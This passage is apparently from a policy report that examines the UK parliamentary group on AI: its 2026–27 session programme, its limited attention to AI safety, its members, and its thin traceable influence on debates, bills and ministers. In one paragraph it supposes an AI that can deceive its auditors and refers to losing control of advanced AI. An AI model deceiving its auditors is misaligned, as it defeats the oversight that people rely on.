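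Nobody openly disagreed with Clement-Jones. Dawn Butler, the vice-chair who hosted the event, put more weight on discrimination. She said that much medical research had relied on white men, and that AI trained on it would carry the same bias unless developers deliberately worked to prevent it. Lewis Keating of Deloitte supported the case for trust with his firm's finding that only half of citizens trust organisations to use AI responsibly.

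The two other business witnesses, Tamara Quinn of Osborne Clarke and Amit Kumar of Santander, had a different emphasis. Quinn warned that AI could use detailed personal profiles to exploit people's weaknesses, but she also wanted regulators to avoid excessive burdens on companies. Kumar thought strong rules already existed and that the problem was applying them to particular uses. He said banks should decide for themselves how much inaccuracy they could tolerate. Customers whose applications are wrongly refused might set a different limit.

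Jonny Hoyle, a social work leader at North Yorkshire Council, said in evidence that he had once asked for his own childhood care records and received boxes of badly redacted paper, when he wanted to know only a couple of things. He thought AI might make that process more humane. It might also help social workers map the adults around a child, though he feared it could wrongly mark someone as a danger. He compared good regulation to the brakes on a Formula One car, which let it go fast safely.

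### How much attention AI safety receives

The group's June 2026 programme lists 14 evidence sessions for 2026 and 2027, not counting joint events. Sessions dated after June 2026 were still plans when the programme appeared. None of the 14 has AI safety as its headline subject, though the questions for about half of them raise safety in a broad sense. APPG AI also lists "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance" as one of its 32 key areas of interest.

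| Session | Questions related to safety |
|---|---|
| Horizon scanning, January 2026 | How to evaluate, align and safely deploy more general AI; international oversight of the most powerful models |
| AI Growth Zones, March 2026 | Safety by design and testing within the zones |
| AI without borders, September 2026 | International frameworks for safe deployment; safeguards for military AI |
| Autonomous vehicles, October 2026 | Testing, certification and liability |
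| Welfare, November 2026 | Audits, human oversight and responsibility for harm |
| Human autonomy, May 2027 | Consent and hidden influence on people's choices |
| National security, September 2027 | Autonomous weapons; protection of critical infrastructure |

Most of these questions are about particular uses of AI. Only the horizon-scanning session has questions about making general AI safe, and its speakers barely discussed them. The national security session could cover severe harm, but mainly harm from weapons and hostile states rather than from AI that people cannot control. The other seven sessions cover technological sovereignty, young people's views, robotics, hardware, education, the environment and inequality.

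There is a reasonable case for this breadth. The group meets only six or seven times a year, and its members need to understand AI in schools, hospitals and benefit offices, where it already affects their constituents. Cave argued in 2017 that the problems are connected, so early work on accountability or transparency would also help with more powerful systems later. A wide programme can also bring in people who would not be invited to talk about industrial strategy. APPG AI's *AI and our Spiritual and Cultural Lives* (2025) lists Silkie Carlo of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch among those involved.

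The case against starts from the size of the possible harm. If Brundage was right that human-level AI is likely this century and would pose deep safety problems, an occasional sub-question is too little. Cave's order of priorities also looks harder to defend than it did, because nine years of rapid progress have brought his long-term concerns closer. Parliament would not learn from auditing a benefits system what to do about an AI that can deceive its auditors. For that it needs witnesses who study such systems, and the group is unlikely to invite them to a session on welfare or self-driving cars.

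The range of topics does not really explain the omission, though, since one session on severe risks would leave 13 for everything else. The group has made room for a neglected subject before. In its programme, it calls the session on human autonomy a "uniquely fresh and necessary addition", saying that no existing meeting directly addresses the subject. The same reasoning would support a session on losing control of advanced AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, both on the advisory board, could help find speakers.

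## How far the group has informed Parliament and government

People connected with the group are confident that Parliament and government use what its speakers say. Metcalfe, in *Driving Science & Technology*, calls the group's contact with researchers and industry "crucial for Parliamentarians and researchers alike". APPG AI describes itself as a "recognisable forum" in AI policy at home and abroad. The University of Sheffield, announcing that one of its professors had joined the advisory board, changed this to "a globally recognised forum" and copied much of the rest of the group's description of itself, so its announcement is hardly an independent endorsement. Neither the group's programme nor the university's announcement mentions a law or policy that the group changed.

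### Who belongs and who attends

Counting its officers, the group had 49 parliamentary members in June 2026.

| Party or group | MPs | Peers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Conservative | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Liberal Democrat | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Crossbench (peers who belong to no party) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Others | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 17 | 49 |

The group's MPs make up about one in twenty members of the Commons. Reform UK and the Greens have no members on the group's list, and the only Conservative peer is the vice-chair, Lord Ranger. Some members are well placed to use what they learn. Liam Byrne chairs the Commons select committee on business, which has been examining AI. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, has proposed a bill to give the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, a permanent basis in law.

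The programme gives no figures for how many of the 49 attend, and photographs are the best public evidence. They show six parliamentarians at the January 2026 meeting. A caption in APPG AI's *AI and Government* (2025) names at least four at the meeting a year earlier: the two co-chairs, the Bishop of Oxford and Baroness Uddin. Others may have attended without being photographed. Even so, most attendees are probably guests, and the parliamentarians may often be the same few enthusiasts.

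Even a small audience can be worth having if its members use the evidence, but no ordinary member seems to have said publicly what they learned from the group. In a Lords debate on AI regulation on 4 June 2026, Uddin, one of the group's honorary vice-chairs, praised the expert meetings of two other APPGs, on digital identity and on cyber security, but did not mention APPG AI.

### Mentions in debates and bills

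That debate is a good test because it was about whether the UK needs an AI law covering every sector. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who was a vice-chair of the group until December 2023, opened it. Uddin, Tarassenko, Clement-Jones and Lord Taylor of Warwick, the other honorary vice-chair, also spoke. None of the five refers to the group in their speech, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) from Hansard, the official record of debates.

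Clement-Jones declared an interest as an adviser to the law firm DLA Piper, but did not mention that he was co-chair of the group. He cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both want binding rules. He also cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

His earlier speeches are similar. In May 2022 he discussed the National AI Strategy at some length (Parallel Parliament, 2022) but did not mention that APPG AI had met about it two months earlier. He did cite a report by a different APPG, on diversity in science and engineering, so he had no general objection to citing APPGs.

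Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* contains Lord Clement-Jones's full speech of 24 July 2023, in which he said the government's AI White Paper amounted to "toothless exhortation" of regulators. He mentioned the Lords committee he had chaired in 2017–18, but again did not mention the group. UK Parliament's notice of the debate, *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), describes him as a member of the committee on AI in weapon systems.

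On 24 October 2023, Lord Clement-Jones quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2026 he quoted Russell again, on Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because peers often have only a few minutes to speak, and citing a Nobel laureate or a poll will usually persuade more people than citing a meeting in a committee room. Clement-Jones may have absorbed arguments at the group and repeated them without saying where he heard them. Still, he wrote in favour of a common framework for AI in July 2017, four months after the group's first evidence meeting, so most of what the group has heard came too late to have given him that idea.

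Other ideas are just as hard to trace. At the group's meeting on industrial policy on 15 May 2023, Zoe Webster of BT said that the White Paper's five principles should have statutory force. Lord Ravensdale suggested the same when he opened the Lords debate of 24 July (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He was not one of the group's officers, and the White Paper had already raised the possibility of a statutory duty, so he need not have got the idea from Webster.

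When the co-chairs do name the group, they do so to show a credential or declare an interest. A UK Parliament transcript shows that Metcalfe declared his post when a Commons committee began its inquiry into AI governance. Clement-Jones mentioned his nine years as co-chair in the January 2026 exchange on superintelligence. Gardner gave her title during a Commons discussion of social media algorithms in July 2025, but Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025) shows that she based her argument on evidence from the select committee she also sat on.

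The group held its session on AI Growth Zones on 9 March 2026, and Gardner spoke in a Commons debate on technological sovereignty the next day, the closest match in timing between a session and a speech in Parliament. According to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty Debate* (2026), she welcomed the zones and asked how the government would check that the promised investment happened and did any good. The group had planned to ask what success would look like. She may well have had the meeting in mind, but she did not say so and would have had views on growth zones anyway.

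The group has no clear link to legislation either. Clement-Jones's bill on automated decisions by public bodies had its second reading (its first main debate) on 13 December 2024. The group's meeting on AI in government came five weeks later, so it cannot have shaped the bill. Sandra Wachter's September 2017 evidence on people's right to contest automated decisions is a more plausible source. Clement-Jones chaired the meeting where she gave it, but he was also leading the Lords AI committee at the time and had many other chances to hear the argument.

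The bill did at least prompt a ministerial letter about the debate. In that letter, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, Baroness Jones (2025) pointed to 14 newly published records of algorithms in the public sector.

Holmes brought in a broader bill on AI regulation, and Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records his speech introducing it on 22 March 2024. He had presumably learned something from the group in his five years as a vice-chair, but he had also served on the Lords AI committee and helped lead an inquiry for the APPG on data analytics.

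Policy Connect, the think tank behind that inquiry, names Clement-Jones as one of its other leaders. The inquiry's report, *An Ethical AI Future* (Muirhead, 2023), reviewed the AI White Paper and came out on 19 June 2023. APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) came from a meeting on the same subject six days earlier. Clement-Jones was therefore working on the same government document through two informal groups at once, which made it hard for outsiders to tell which group had informed his later speeches.

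APPG AI is not the only APPG that Parliament can consult on AI. CMS's *Artificial Intelligence at Work and “people first” AI Regulation* explains that in November 2021 a third group, on the future of work, proposed a new framework for regulating AI in the workplace.

### Officers who became ministers

Parallel Parliament lists Viscount Camrose as a vice-chair of the group for a single day, 22 February 2023. About two weeks later he became the minister who answered for the government on AI in the Lords. The single day is probably a result of how the dates were recorded. The page shows four officers joining on 21 November 2018 and four more on 23 March 2022, which suggests that its dates are those of new editions of the register. Camrose may have been vice-chair for a few weeks and stepped down when he joined the government. By May 2025, when his party was in opposition, APPG AI (2025) listed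 him as an ordinary member. He was not on the June 2026 list.

The connection gave the group no apparent influence over Camrose. When he replied to Clement-Jones's sandwich-shop question in October 2023, he said that nobody yet understood AI's risks or potential well enough to regulate without acting prematurely.

Two Labour officers also became ministers after the 2024 election. Darren Jones, an officer from February 2020 to January 2023, became a Treasury minister. Justin Madders, a vice-chair from November 2018 to December 2023, was minister for employment rights until September 2025. In a debate in June 2023, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jones introduced himself as chair of the Business and Trade Committee and said he would be interested in serving on an AI committee if there was one.

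Madders was himself on the Business and Trade Committee by July 2026. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) lists him among seven MPs at a hearing with ministers that month. Two of the others, Byrne and Dan Aldridge, were current members of APPG AI.

None of these careers shows that the group influenced policy. An MP already interested in AI is likely to join the group, speak in AI debates and seek a place on a committee that deals with AI. A cross-party group with well over a dozen officers will also have former officers in government whichever party wins. Better evidence would be a minister or a departmental document linking a decision to something a witness told the group. No such evidence has surfaced for Camrose, Jones or Madders.

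### What the government has answered

The group's clearest direct contact with government policy was on 26 February 2024, when Saqib Bhatti, then minister for technology and the digital economy, met the group to discuss AI regulation. According to APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), he offered to come after running into Metcalfe. Bhatti praised the group for thinking about AI as early as 2016. He said the voluntary approach to the most capable systems was working, but binding measures would eventually be necessary.

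Representatives of two companies then gave their views. Webster supported compulsory reporting by developers and wanted the promises AI companies made around the 2023 Bletchley safety summit to become binding "sooner rather than later". She said she was shocked at how little suppliers could tell BT about the AI they were trying to sell. Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep up with companies that could outspend them. The agenda included time for Bhatti to reply and for members to question him.

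This access was useful to both the companies and the parliamentarians. But the government had published its response to the consultation on 6 February, so the meeting came nearly three weeks too late to affect it. The group held its earlier meeting on the White Paper while the consultation was still open, but the brief from that meeting did not appear until July 2023, after the deadline.

There is no sign that the government has published a reply to any of the group's briefs or that a minister has cited one. The secretariat sends the briefs to policymakers, and ministers may have read them or discussed them privately. It would be easier to believe the briefs had an effect if the group published a list of its recommendations and what happened to each.

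Clement-Jones's Lords committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. It covered much of the same ground as the group's findings of December 2017, including investment, skills, jobs and the use of AI in government. The government replied to the report, and the Lords checked on progress in 2020.

On 14 October that year, Clement-Jones led the questioning of two ministers and a senior official (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, 2020). When another former member of the AI committee asked whether an ethical framework should have a statutory basis, the minister Caroline Dinenage said existing law was enough for now. Clement-Jones asked which uses of AI might be early candidates for regulation, and the official, Lorna Gratton, had none to suggest. The answers were thin, but they were on the record, so people could hold the government to them.

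The follow-up report, published in December 2020, mainly called for a Cabinet committee to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). The government refused to create the committee but agreed to publish a national strategy, which appeared in September 2021. Clement-Jones reviewed the results in the Lords in May 2022 and called the evidence of success "clearly mixed". The Lords committee cannot take all the credit for the strategy, which had other supporters, including the government's own AI Council, but its proposal can be traced from the report to the government's reply and the published strategy.

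The Joint Committee on Human Rights held a formal inquiry in 2026, with more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions, including one with the AI minister. In its report of 14 September, the committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government's reply was due within two months. In the report's introduction, the committee acknowledged the work of four earlier select committees, including the one Clement-Jones had chaired, but not that of APPG AI.

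The group's headline recommendation in December 2017, a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, has now been fulfilled, or nearly. On 20 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Kanishka Narayan that title, in a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department, with a right to attend Cabinet. The group deserves some credit for foresight, but eight and a half years had passed, AI had become far more important, and nobody appears to have connected the appointment with the group.

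### Where AI legislation stands

Narayan took up his post as the government was reorganising responsibility for AI. *'Phenomenal waste of time': Burnham slammed over tech and AI moves* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 21 July that Burnham was abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI minister now works partly from the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Peers put an urgent question about the change, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the new government came under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

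By then the previous government's plan for an AI law had faded. In 2024, Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The science minister, Lord Vallance, was still committed to AI legislation in April 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That July, he stressed that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

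In January 2026 another minister, Baroness Lloyd, told peers that the "vast majority of AI" should be "regulated at the point of use", which means policing how organisations use AI rather than how companies build it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). APPG AI's brief in February recommended much the same, but the government had settled on this approach before the group met.

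The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the year, had no AI bill. It did include a bill on regulation and growth that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. On 4 June, Clement-Jones called the promise of binding rules "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" and warned that successful trials under the growth bill could lead ministers to set aside existing law permanently.

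When a Conservative peer pressed Lloyd to explain the change, she argued that AI has too many uses for one set of rules and that regulators know their own sectors best. Holmes asked what would happen in fields with no competent regulator. Clement-Jones had pointed out the same gap in July 2023.

The change of prime minister has slightly reopened the question. Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September 2026, two days after the human rights committee's report. Narayan (2026) replied within a week that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and agreed to meet Byrne's committee in October. He did not promise a bill, and the UK still has no general law on AI. Byrne is also a member of APPG AI, but he wrote to Narayan and received the reply as chair of a select committee.
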